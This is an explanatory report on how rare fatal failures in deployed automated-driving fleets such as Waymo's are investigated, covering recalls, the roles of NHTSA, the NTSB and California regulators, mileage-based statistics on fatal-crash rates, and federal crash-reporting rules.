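# How to investigate and fix rare fatal failures in deployed AI fleets

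## Deployed fleets, incidents and the bodies that investigate them

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, then drove past it while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. About 3,000 other cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, used the same generation of driving software.

A fleet is all the deployed copies of a system that run the same or nearly the same software, whether they are robotaxis or software agents. When one copy fails, an investigator has to explain that failure and find out whether the other copies would fail the same way. Much of the practical experience comes from automated driving in the United States, where federal and state agencies already investigate such failures and publish a good part of what they learn.

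An incident is an event in which a deployed system caused or contributed to harm, or behaved in a way that could have caused it. A near miss is an incident that caused no harm but could have in slightly different circumstances, for instance if a child had been crossing in front of the Austin bus. A failure mode is a repeatable way a system goes wrong under particular conditions.

Incidents that look alike to a bystander can come from different failure modes. In the fall of 2025, Waymo traced a run of school-bus violations to its prediction software. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal investigator, describes a human error in the January case. The car stopped and sent a human adviser in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active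 signals?", and the adviser wrongly answered "No". The board had not determined a probable cause when it published these facts in March.

### One fault, many copies

Six vehicles passed the Austin bus that morning, one Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars. The trade magazine School Bus Fleet reported that Austin's school district had counted thousands of such violations in the school year, most of them by human drivers. Each of those drivers made a separate mistake, and fining one doesn't change how the rest drive. But if Waymo's software causes a mistake, every car running that software could make it under the same conditions.

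An update can put such a fault into a whole fleet. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, explains how this happened with the school buses. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The trouble began only with a software release of August 20, 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After that change, a car that had stopped for a school bus could compute that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known event followed on September 22. In November a further update, intended to fix the fault, reached all 3,067 affected cars in twelve days, faster than any traffic campaign could change the habits of that many human drivers.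 A year later NHTSA was asking whether the update had worked.

Cars running the same software can also fail together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on May 18, 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. If seven human drivers had done this in one day, investigators would first suspect that the closure was badly marked. Waymo attributed the failures to its own software, which gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The recall covered 3,871 cars and software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have been in the fleet for years before the right conditions exposed it.

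Cars in one fleet may run different software releases and work in different operational design domains, which are the conditions a system is designed to work in, such as particular roads, speeds, weather and times of day. The construction-zone recall, for example, did not cover cars that could not drive on freeways without a human. An investigator who suspects a shared fault therefore has to find out which copies of the software have it and what triggers it. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) accordingly required Waymo to give the exact software version in each car at the time of each school-bus incident.

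From the start, NHTSA treated one car's failure as evidence about the whole fleet. It opened its school-bus inquiry in October 2025 based on a single media report, about a Waymo car that drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so the agency judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Austin's school district alone later documented 19, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

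### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5. A Level 1 system either steers or controls speed. A Level 2 system, called partial automation, does both while a human driver supervises throughout. From Level 3 upward the system does all the driving, at least within set conditions, and the standard calls it an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system can still hand the task back to a human, who must be ready to take it. A Level 4 system has to cope with its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop, though only within its design domain, the conditions it was designed for. A Level 5 system would drive anywhere a human could. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. Despite its name, the version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that customers were using in 2023 was Level 2.

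After a Level 2 crash, the investigator has to establish whether the system detected the hazard, whether it warned the driver early enough, and whether the driver was watching. In November 2023 a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged struck and killed a 71-year-old woman in Arizona who had left her car to direct traffic after an earlier crash in sun glare. NHTSA later investigated this and similar crashes. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), the agency found that the software had failed to detect common conditions that impair its cameras' view and had not given drivers enough time to react. The second failure concerns the handover to a human, so it would not arise in a car without a driver.

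When nobody on board is supervising, investigators turn to the system and the company's operation behind it, which still includes people. In remote assistance, a distant human advises a driverless vehicle that asks for help, and the wrong answer from Michigan shows how this can fail. An investigator then wants to know what the adviser could see, how the software phrased the question and what training the adviser had. In its request to Waymo, NHTSA also demanded video of any remote assistance and the time of each call for help.

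### Who investigates

The company investigates first, aiming to find the fault and keep its service running. It holds nearly all the data, and if it owns the cars, as Waymo does, it can restrict or update them without asking anyone. At Waymo, a Field Safety Committee decides on operating limits and urgent fixes, and a Safety Board decides on recalls. They can act within hours. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road and drove on at reduced speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo restricted its fleet the same day wherever fast roads were likely to flood, and decided on a recall four days later. The school-bus fault took ten weeks from the first known event to the recall decision. The weakness of a company's inquiry is that the company is judging its own product, and outsiders see mainly what it has to file.

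NHTSA looks for safety defects and tries to make manufacturers remedy them. Its Office of Defects Investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation and moves on to an engineering analysis if the evaluation supports the concern. NHTSA has to investigate before it can seek to compel a recall, the legal process by which a manufacturer declares and remedies a safety defect. A manufacturer can recall voluntarily at any point, as Waymo did less than eight weeks after NHTSA opened the school-bus evaluation. NHTSA can also demand information. It wrote to Waymo asking for causes, failure modes, videos and design changes, and asking how the company decides to ground its fleet. An incomplete answer could cost Waymo up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

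NHTSA has often missed its own deadlines for defect investigations. Its targets are 120 days for a preliminary evaluation and a year for an engineering analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). The DOT Office of Inspector General (2023), the Transportation Department's auditor, found that the defects office missed its time goals for all five types of investigation the auditor examined. Insurance Journal reported that 26 of the 27 investigations in the auditor's sample from 2018 and 2019 ran late. That sample predates driverless fleets of any size, but the Tesla inquiry into poor visibility suggests that hard cases are still slow. NHTSA opened that inquiry in October 2024 and did not raise it to an engineering analysis, covering about 3.2 million cars, until March 2026.

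The NTSB, by contrast, aims to establish how an event happened and what would prevent another, regardless of who would have to act. The federal statute, as published by GovInfo, lets the board choose which highway accidents to investigate, and its staff can examine and test vehicles. Since a 2024 amendment, set out in CounselStack's *49 U.S.C. Chapter 11*, the board works concurrently with any state investigation, including a criminal one, and both sides must have timely access to the information they need. Organizations that know about the event take part as parties, which in Austin are the school district and Waymo. But the board cannot order changes. In testimony on railroad crossings, the NTSB's chair said the agency has no authority to set operating standards and works through investigations and recommendations.

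An NTSB investigation is also slow by design. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, expected a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one after 12 to 24 months. He told people who thought the case too minor for the board because nobody had been hurt that the whole industry can use the board's recommendations, whereas Waymo would keep the lessons of its own inquiry to itself. A fault shared across a fleet is also worth investigating before anyone is hurt because the fleet may repeat the event many times, and a child may be in the road on one of those occasions.

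States decide whether a driverless fleet may use their roads, and their rules differ. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses testing and deployment, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) sets the conditions for charging fares. Permit decisions can take months. CPUC (2026) approved in August a filing that Waymo had made in January. Enforcement can be much quicker, but until 2026 the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that the DMV had acted against only two companies. When cars run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, blocked emergency crews and hit a fire truck in August 2023, the DMV arranged for the company to halve its fleet voluntarily, because the rules did not let it order a partial restriction.

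The California DMV can now impose limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). On November 11, 2026, within days of new incidents in which Waymo cars entered a freeway construction closure, the DMV barred the company from the state's freeways until it shows that it has corrected the problem, as KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported. The ban applies only in California, but a software fault can also affect cars in other states. Waymo itself paused freeway rides in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

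Police deal with the scene and with traffic law, usually within hours or days. In Denver in August 2026, they cited a human driver for following too closely after a crash with a Waymo car (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Waymo said the driver hit its car from behind as it yielded to a pedestrian. Police judge fault in each crash separately, so they can miss a problem that spans many crashes. A car can brake so oddly that others keep hitting it, yet not be at fault in any single crash. NHTSA investigated Cruise over such hard braking in 2023 and closed the case after a software recall.

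Police also have no driver to ticket when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Since July 1, 2026, California officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer instead, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The manufacturer must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer saw a clear danger of injury.

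Civil courts decide who pays damages and can force a company to produce documents, but lawsuits tend to take years. The daughter of the woman killed in Arizona in 2023 sued Tesla and the driver, and the parties settled in June 2026 (Chen, 2026, *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving*). Neither side disclosed the terms.

### Rare, public and fatal

Investigators have few of the worst failures to study. By the California Assembly's count, companies reported two deaths and 218 injury crashes involving automated vehicles to NHTSA between 2021 and June 2026. Seven of the injury crashes were serious. Even a death may reveal little about the software. *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (CBS News, 2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026, when a car struck a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Near misses are more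 common and often come from failure modes that could kill, which is the main reason to investigate them as seriously as crashes.

Publicity creates pressure to explain an incident before anyone has looked at the data. On the morning of October 22, 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California. A local news site had published the story by 10:32. The headline, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo* (Barmann, 2026), presented the self-driving mode as fact, but the summary said only that the car was "reportedly" in that mode. Companies feel the same pressure, and an early account is awkward to take back once regulators and reporters have relied on it.

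A death also removes a witness, causes harm that no update can repair, and exposes the company to legal claims. The company's engineers need to write down candidly what went wrong, but its lawyers know that the other side may read what they write. If the case settles, as the Arizona one did, no court will make findings that others could learn from.

The work after an incident comes down to seven tasks:

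1. Report the incident to people outside the team that runs the system. For certain crashes NHTSA's Standing General Order makes this a legal duty.
2. Preserve the recordings, the logs and the exact software version.
3. Decide whether the fleet keeps running, runs under limits or stands down, meaning that it stops until the company understands or fixes the hazard.
4. Find the causes, including those in remote assistance, training and management.
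5. Fix every copy that has the fault.
6. Verify that the fix works on the road and has not brought in a new fault.
7. Share the findings with others who run similar systems.

In practice, the steps don't always happen in the same order. Waymo restricted its cars around flooded roads while still developing the final remedy, and it finished sending out the school-bus update two weeks before deciding to declare a recall.

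## What a fleet's mileage can show about rare fatal failures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is enough to estimate fairly accurately how often they get into ordinary injury crashes. Deaths are so much rarer that the same mileage provides only limited evidence about their rate, and a fault that occurs only in one unusual situation may not show up in the totals at all.

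### How many miles without a death

Suppose that a fleet's fatal crashes happen independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per mile. The number of them in N miles then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λN). Someone who has seen none will want to know the highest rate that is still believable. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time:

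e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λN = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and λ ≈ 3/N.

According to the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/N after N miles without the event. If a fleet has driven 30 million miles without a death, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its rate is below about one death per 10 million miles. The true rate may be far lower.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organization RAND, calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it was as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock treated each mile as a separate trial that the car survives with probability R, so that n miles without a death give a confidence of C = 1 − R^n, but the two methods agree when the death rate is this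 low. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Ten thousand cars would need six weeks, as Kalra (2016) pointed out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, but by then the cars would already be in wide use.

One death raises the bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N. The mileage needed to show the same rate rises from 275 million to roughly 435 million with one death and 580 million with two.

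Proving that a fleet is somewhat better than human drivers takes far more driving than proving that it is no worse. Call the human rate λ₀ and the fleet's true rate λ₁. For 95% confidence, and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, Kalra and Paddock's formula is

n = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁))².

If the fleet's true death rate is 20% lower, the required mileage n is about 11 billion miles. Five billion miles would give only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. If the rate is only 5% lower, n rises to 215 billion miles, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates.

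Large improvements are much easier to prove. The formula uses an approximation that fails when very few deaths are expected, but the Poisson distribution can be used directly. If a fleet's true death rate per mile were 80% below the 2013 human average, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of showing that it beats that average. Waymo could reach that total within a couple of years. The human rate may change in the meantime, though. Kalra and Paddock noted that it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

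### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

On its safety website, Waymo compares its crash rates with those of people driving in the same places, and publishes the underlying data for others to check. It calculates its rates from the crashes it must report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order and its driverless miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes no matter who caused them and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo.

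The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Crash rates vary within a county, so Waymo gives more weight to the parts where its own cars drive most. It also raises the benchmark's count of injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of them to the police. It doesn't correct for underreporting of crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries.

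Both rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human-driven cars each travel 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles driven but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo records only its own cars' miles, so comparing its rate with the human rate of crashes per mile would make an equally safe fleet look twice as dangerous.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
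|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Waymo's percentages work out to about 183 injury crashes, compared with about 1,024 expected at the human rate, and about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with 58 expected. Waymo uses exact Poisson intervals for its crash rates. Treating the human rate as known, the same method gives 95% intervals of roughly 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in crashes with a serious injury or death.

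Those intervals account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. The correction for unreported injuries may be wrong, since underreporting may differ from city to city. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an outside study from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reached a similar result with a different method. The researchers read companies' crash narratives and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which were 22% of the total. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

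The study still depended on mileage that Waymo discloses voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types. This method covers every company that reports to NHTSA, but it can't show whether any of them crashes more or less often than human drivers do.

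The human average also includes drunk drivers, exhausted drivers and old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap. No equally good comparison exists with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

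### What the miles show about deaths

Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because, it says, its cars have driven too few miles for one to be statistically significant. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, there would be roughly three deaths in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars were involved in two crashes over that distance that each killed one person.

The first happened in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo was stopped at a red light with another car behind it when an SUV hit both cars at high speed, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. One person died and five were injured in the six-car pileup. Waymo's report to NHTSA (2025) lists its car's speed as 0 mph.

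Waymo told NHTSA that in September 2025 a motorcycle struck the rear left corner of one of its cars in Tempe, Arizona, while the car was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the road. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* adds that another car then hit the motorcycle and that the rider died.

The Dallas death of August 2026, in which a car struck a man who then hit a Waymo, happened too late to be included in the analysis, which also does not cover Dallas. Reyes Law, a law firm that counted these three fatal crashes, found nothing in the records to establish that a Waymo had caused a death.

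With two deaths, the 95% upper bound is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million, or about 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is twice the 2013 human average, so the record is compatible with a fleet that is much safer than human drivers or one that is somewhat worse. Counting only deaths that a Waymo is known to have caused would lower the count to zero and the bound to about 1.1, but the comparison would be biased in Waymo's favor because the human figure includes every death, regardless of blame. The human figure is a poor match in any case because it includes freeways, country roads, trucks and motorcycles.

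The result for serious injuries is better evidence. Deaths and serious injuries often come from the same kinds of collision, so a reduction of at least 85% in the two together makes a high death rate from ordinary collisions unlikely. But the result is based on about three crashes. The two fatal crashes may well be among them, and if so, most of the crashes counted involved someone running into the back of a Waymo.

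Waymo also cites simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had these crashes, so replaying them cannot reveal the deaths a fleet investigator most needs to know about, which are those that only a driverless car would cause.

### Old software, new cities and unusual situations

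Waymo pools its miles across software releases. It argues that safety researchers often do this, as when they evaluate automatic braking across several manufacturers, and that splitting the data would make any result less certain. The argument is reasonable for estimating an average. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, and Waymo reported 82% at about 170 million. The figure was still 82% at 271 million, so no release seems to have made the cars much worse overall.

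Miles driven before a fault was introduced provide very little evidence about it. Waymo's cars had already driven more than 100 million miles when the August 2025 release introduced the school-bus fault, and none of those miles could have revealed it. At 4 million miles a week, a new release covers 16 million miles in four weeks. By the rule of three, a fault that nobody has seen by then could still occur as often as about once per 5 million miles.

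The safety record for the most recent miles may also look better than it is. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report, and lists it as unknown until then. Its reported reduction in serious crashes went from 92% at about 170 million miles to 95% at 271 million, which implies that the number of serious crashes stayed at about three while the fleet drove another 100 million miles. That could be real progress, or some police reports may not have arrived yet.

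Driving conditions change when a fleet enters a new city. In the areas where Waymo drives, human drivers have about four times as many serious crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. None of the five cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) reported a related objection from analysts, that the data come only from urban roads mapped in advance.

Miles driven in one city are therefore weak evidence about safety in another, and a fleet has driven few miles in a newer city. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, meaning it had none in 8.6 million miles. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. A fleet of average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving that far without a serious crash. Small samples can also make a fleet look worse than it is. IIHS found that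 Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but that figure is based on very few crashes.

Even in a familiar city, a good average can hide a bad rate in one situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past some awkward kind of road closure, and Waymo's cars have twenty times as many injury crashes per mile there as human drivers have on average. Over 271 million miles, that would add two crashes to a total of about 183, an increase nobody would notice.

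Crash totals are an especially imprecise way to find software faults because other people cause so many of the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. By Waymo's count, rear-end collisions between vehicles account for 88 of its injury crashes, close to half. Among the injury crash types for which Waymo reports a significant difference from human drivers, its advantage is smallest for these collisions, at 48%, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

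An injury rate leaves out some failures, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without touching anyone. The comparison also excludes freeway crashes, because Waymo has too few freeway miles to compare. An 82% reduction on surface streets was therefore not evidence against California's freeway ban of November 2026, reported in KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

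### A fault that appears once in 20 million miles

If a fault appears on average once per 20 million miles, the average wait for the first event is 20 million divided by the fleet's weekly mileage. That is 50 weeks for a fleet that drives 0.4 million miles a week and 5 weeks for one that drives 4 million, which is about what Waymo reported in its update at 170 million miles. The actual wait varies widely, and the probability of seeing no event in the first t weeks is e^(−t/average wait).

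| | 0.4 million miles a week | 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first event | 50 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Even chance of having seen it | after 35 weeks | after 3.5 weeks |
| 95% chance of having seen it | after 150 weeks | after 15 weeks |
| Expected events in a year | 1 | 10 |

The software is equally faulty in both fleets. The small one may run for two years without anyone suspecting a problem, and a company that tests a release for a million miles before launch has a 95% chance of missing the fault. If its fleet then grows tenfold, the fault will seem to appear suddenly, and people may blame the latest update even though the fault was there before it.

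Faults show up sooner in a larger fleet, but they also recur more often. Waymo decided on a recall ten weeks after the first known school-bus event. In that time, the small fleet in this example would have 0.2 further events on average, and the large fleet would have two. A company whose fleet grows tenfold therefore has to respond ten times as quickly to keep the expected number of repeats the same.

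Real faults are less regular than this. The school-bus fault could appear only when school buses were running, so a July without failures would not have been evidence that the fault was absent. When seven cars drove into freeway closures on one day in May 2026, the events were hardly independent. When failures cluster, a clean record is weaker evidence than the formula suggests, because the fleet may not yet have met the conditions that cause them.

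### Near misses and traffic violations

Suppose one in ten events from this fault kills somebody. Deaths then come once per 200 million miles, so an investigator of the large fleet who looks only at deaths would wait 50 weeks on average to start work. Looking at near misses too would cut the average wait to five weeks, and on average nine harmless events would come before the first death. There is still a one in ten chance that the first event is fatal, so there may be no warning.

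Near misses are most useful for predicting more failures of the same kind. Waymo's first known school-bus violation came before a series of others, and its construction-zone failures in May came before the ones that led to the freeway ban. Because the cars share their software, one event is a reason to expect another wherever the same conditions occur.

Using nonfatal mistakes to forecast deaths is much harder, because it requires an estimate of how often the same mistake would happen with a person in harm's way. Austin's school district could count the buses that Waymo's cars had passed, but no one could tell from that count alone how often a child would have been stepping into the road.

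Waymo's own figures are evidence against using human drivers' ratio of minor to severe crashes to estimate a fleet's severe crashes. The human benchmark has about 18 injury crashes for every serious one. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would correspond to about ten serious ones, but the company's figures imply three. The estimate was too high here, but it could just as easily be too low for a fault that mostly makes vehicles hit pedestrians at speed.

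There is therefore still little direct evidence on whether a driverless fleet's near misses and violations predict its severe crashes. Waymo has driven far more miles than most fleets, but a study of its serious crashes would have only about three cases, too few to validate any predictor. The reasons to investigate near misses are that the vehicles share software and that an engineer can often see directly how a harmless event might have killed someone.

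People also disagree about what a near miss is. In August 2026 a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father as a Waymo approached. In *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, 2026), the father said the car stopped within 13 feet of her and nearly ran her over. Waymo said the car would not have hit her. To choose between the two accounts, an investigator would need data that Waymo holds on the car's speed, when it detected the child and when it began to brake.

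## Getting incidents reported

An outside investigator can ask a company for its data only after learning that something happened. In the United States, investigators learn of automated-driving crashes mainly through NHTSA's Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes. Before 2021, the agency relied on its general early-warning rules. Under those rules, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026), companies reported quarterly, did not have to identify cars with automation, and could leave out a death unless somebody had already alleged a defect.

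### What companies have to report

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA names and serves with it. There were 106 in May 2026, including vehicle manufacturers, suppliers of automation equipment or software, and operators of cars with an ADS. Car owners and dealers have no duty to report. When several companies are responsible for the same car, one report is enough unless another company has materially different information.

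The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The automated car can be involved without touching anything, if it contributes or allegedly contributes to the impact. For example, it might brake so oddly that the car behind swerves into a third car.

The order covers crashes on public roads if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash ended. A driver's attempt to switch the system on also counts, even if the system did not engage. Without such a window, a company could leave out a crash because the system had handed control back to the driver one second before impact. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) defends the 30-second window on the grounds that handoffs take time and drivers may be confused about which mode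 the car is in.

The clock starts when the company has notice, meaning information from any source and in any form, such as data sent by the car, a customer complaint, a news story or a lawsuit. The company can't wait until it has verified the facts. It has five calendar days to report a crash that

- killed someone,
- sent anyone to a hospital for treatment,
- set off an airbag in any vehicle involved,
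- included a vehicle striking a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, or
- left any vehicle needing a tow, but only if the automated car had an ADS.

Companies with an ADS must also report less severe crashes, by the 15th of the following month, if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They must also report crashes with less damage if their car was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or an object. The rule mostly leaves out minor crashes in which another driver hits the automated car. NHTSA accepts that a stationary car can contribute to such a crash, but has found that reports of minor damage seldom help it find defects.

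A first report may contain little information, since five days is often too short to establish how a crash happened or how badly people were hurt. If the company later receives materially new information on any of nine items in a five-day report, such as the worst injury or whether the system was engaged, it must file an update by the 15th of the next month. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* does not require the company to look for that information.

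NHTSA publishes the reports every month after removing personal details. A company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the automation version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, but people outside the agency may not, and these are among the items they need most to find out whether crashes share a cause.

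Late, incomplete or false reports carry the same daily fines as an incomplete answer to NHTSA's school-bus questions, and the agency can ask the Justice Department to sue. The duty to report lasts for three years from April 24, 2025, when NHTSA issued this version of the order.

### How the order has changed

NHTSA served the first version of its Standing General Order on 108 companies in June 2021, and an amendment that August made no substantive changes (Inside Global Tech, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting*, 2021). Companies initially had one day to report a crash with a serious outcome and ten days to update the report (FenderBender, *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for Advanced Tech Vehicles*, 2021). A later amendment set a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved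 Crashes*, 2023).

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment or vulnerable road user | 1 day | 1 day | 5 days |
| Airbag deployment only | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, ADS | 1 day | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only, Level 2 | 1 day | 5 days | No report |
| Other ADS crashes | Monthly | Monthly | Monthly, with the damage limits above |
| Month with nothing to report | Report anyway | Report anyway | No report |

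The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) still lists a tow-away among the events that must be reported for Level 2 cars. That was the rule when the crashes the NTSB investigated happened, but it ended in June 2025.

NHTSA gave several reasons for dropping the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Commenters had also told NHTSA that the short deadline led to inaccurate reports. And most companies contacted the agency directly after especially noteworthy crashes anyway. These are good reasons for an agency whose investigations take months, although the last one depends on companies volunteering bad news.

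NHTSA estimates that companies now spend 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. It attributes 5,639 of the hours saved to eliminating categories of work, and the rest to simpler rules, companies' growing experience and better estimates. At the agency's average labor cost of about $126 an hour, the saving is roughly $1.5 million a year across some 110 companies.

That figure could be too low, because NHTSA's allowance of two hours per report does not include the cost of keeping staff on call. It could also be too high. NHTSA expects 3,704 Level 2 crash reports a year and says this fits what it has received under the new rules, but the NTSB's figures imply only about 2,900 reported Level 2 incidents in the order's first four and a half years, so the remaining burden may be well below 19,208 hours.

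Critics objected most to the change on tow-aways. When a Level 2 car ends up in a ditch, too damaged to drive, its manufacturer no longer has to report the crash if nobody goes to the hospital and no airbag deploys. Industry analysts warned that regulators would find it harder to catch defects, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla could benefit most from new rules on reporting* (2025). They expected Tesla to benefit most because its cars accounted for more than 800 of the 1,040 Level 2 crashes reported in the previous twelve months.

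NHTSA replied that only 8% of reported crashes were Level 2 tow-aways with no other reporting trigger. The real share may be higher, because companies had left the towing column mostly blank. Losing even 8% of reports may be serious, since the same fault that puts a car in a ditch one day may make it hit a pedestrian the next. Scientific American's *Self-Driving Cars Have New Rules in the U.S. Here’s Why That Matters* reports a similar objection from critics, who say researchers use small incidents to spot patterns early.

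The order also needs separate approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews federal requests for information. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer such a request if it lacks a valid OMB number. The OMB last approved the order in March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, after receiving fourteen comments, most of them supportive, NHTSA announced that it would ask the OMB to reinstate the approval for three more years, with the order unchanged. A gap in approval might give a company grounds to contest a fine for a missing report. NHTSA also plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, but as of May it had not published a proposal.

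### Crashes the manufacturer did not know about

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stopped cars at more than 70 miles per hour. Both were in the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. The first crash, on February 24 in San Antonio, killed the driver of a Honda stopped in the center lane of a freeway. The second, on March 3 in a Philadelphia work zone, killed the drivers of two cars stopped in the left lane.

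Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, when its staff saw a post on an online forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when the NTSB asked it for details. At the time, companies had one day to report a death after learning of it, so a stricter deadline would have made no difference.

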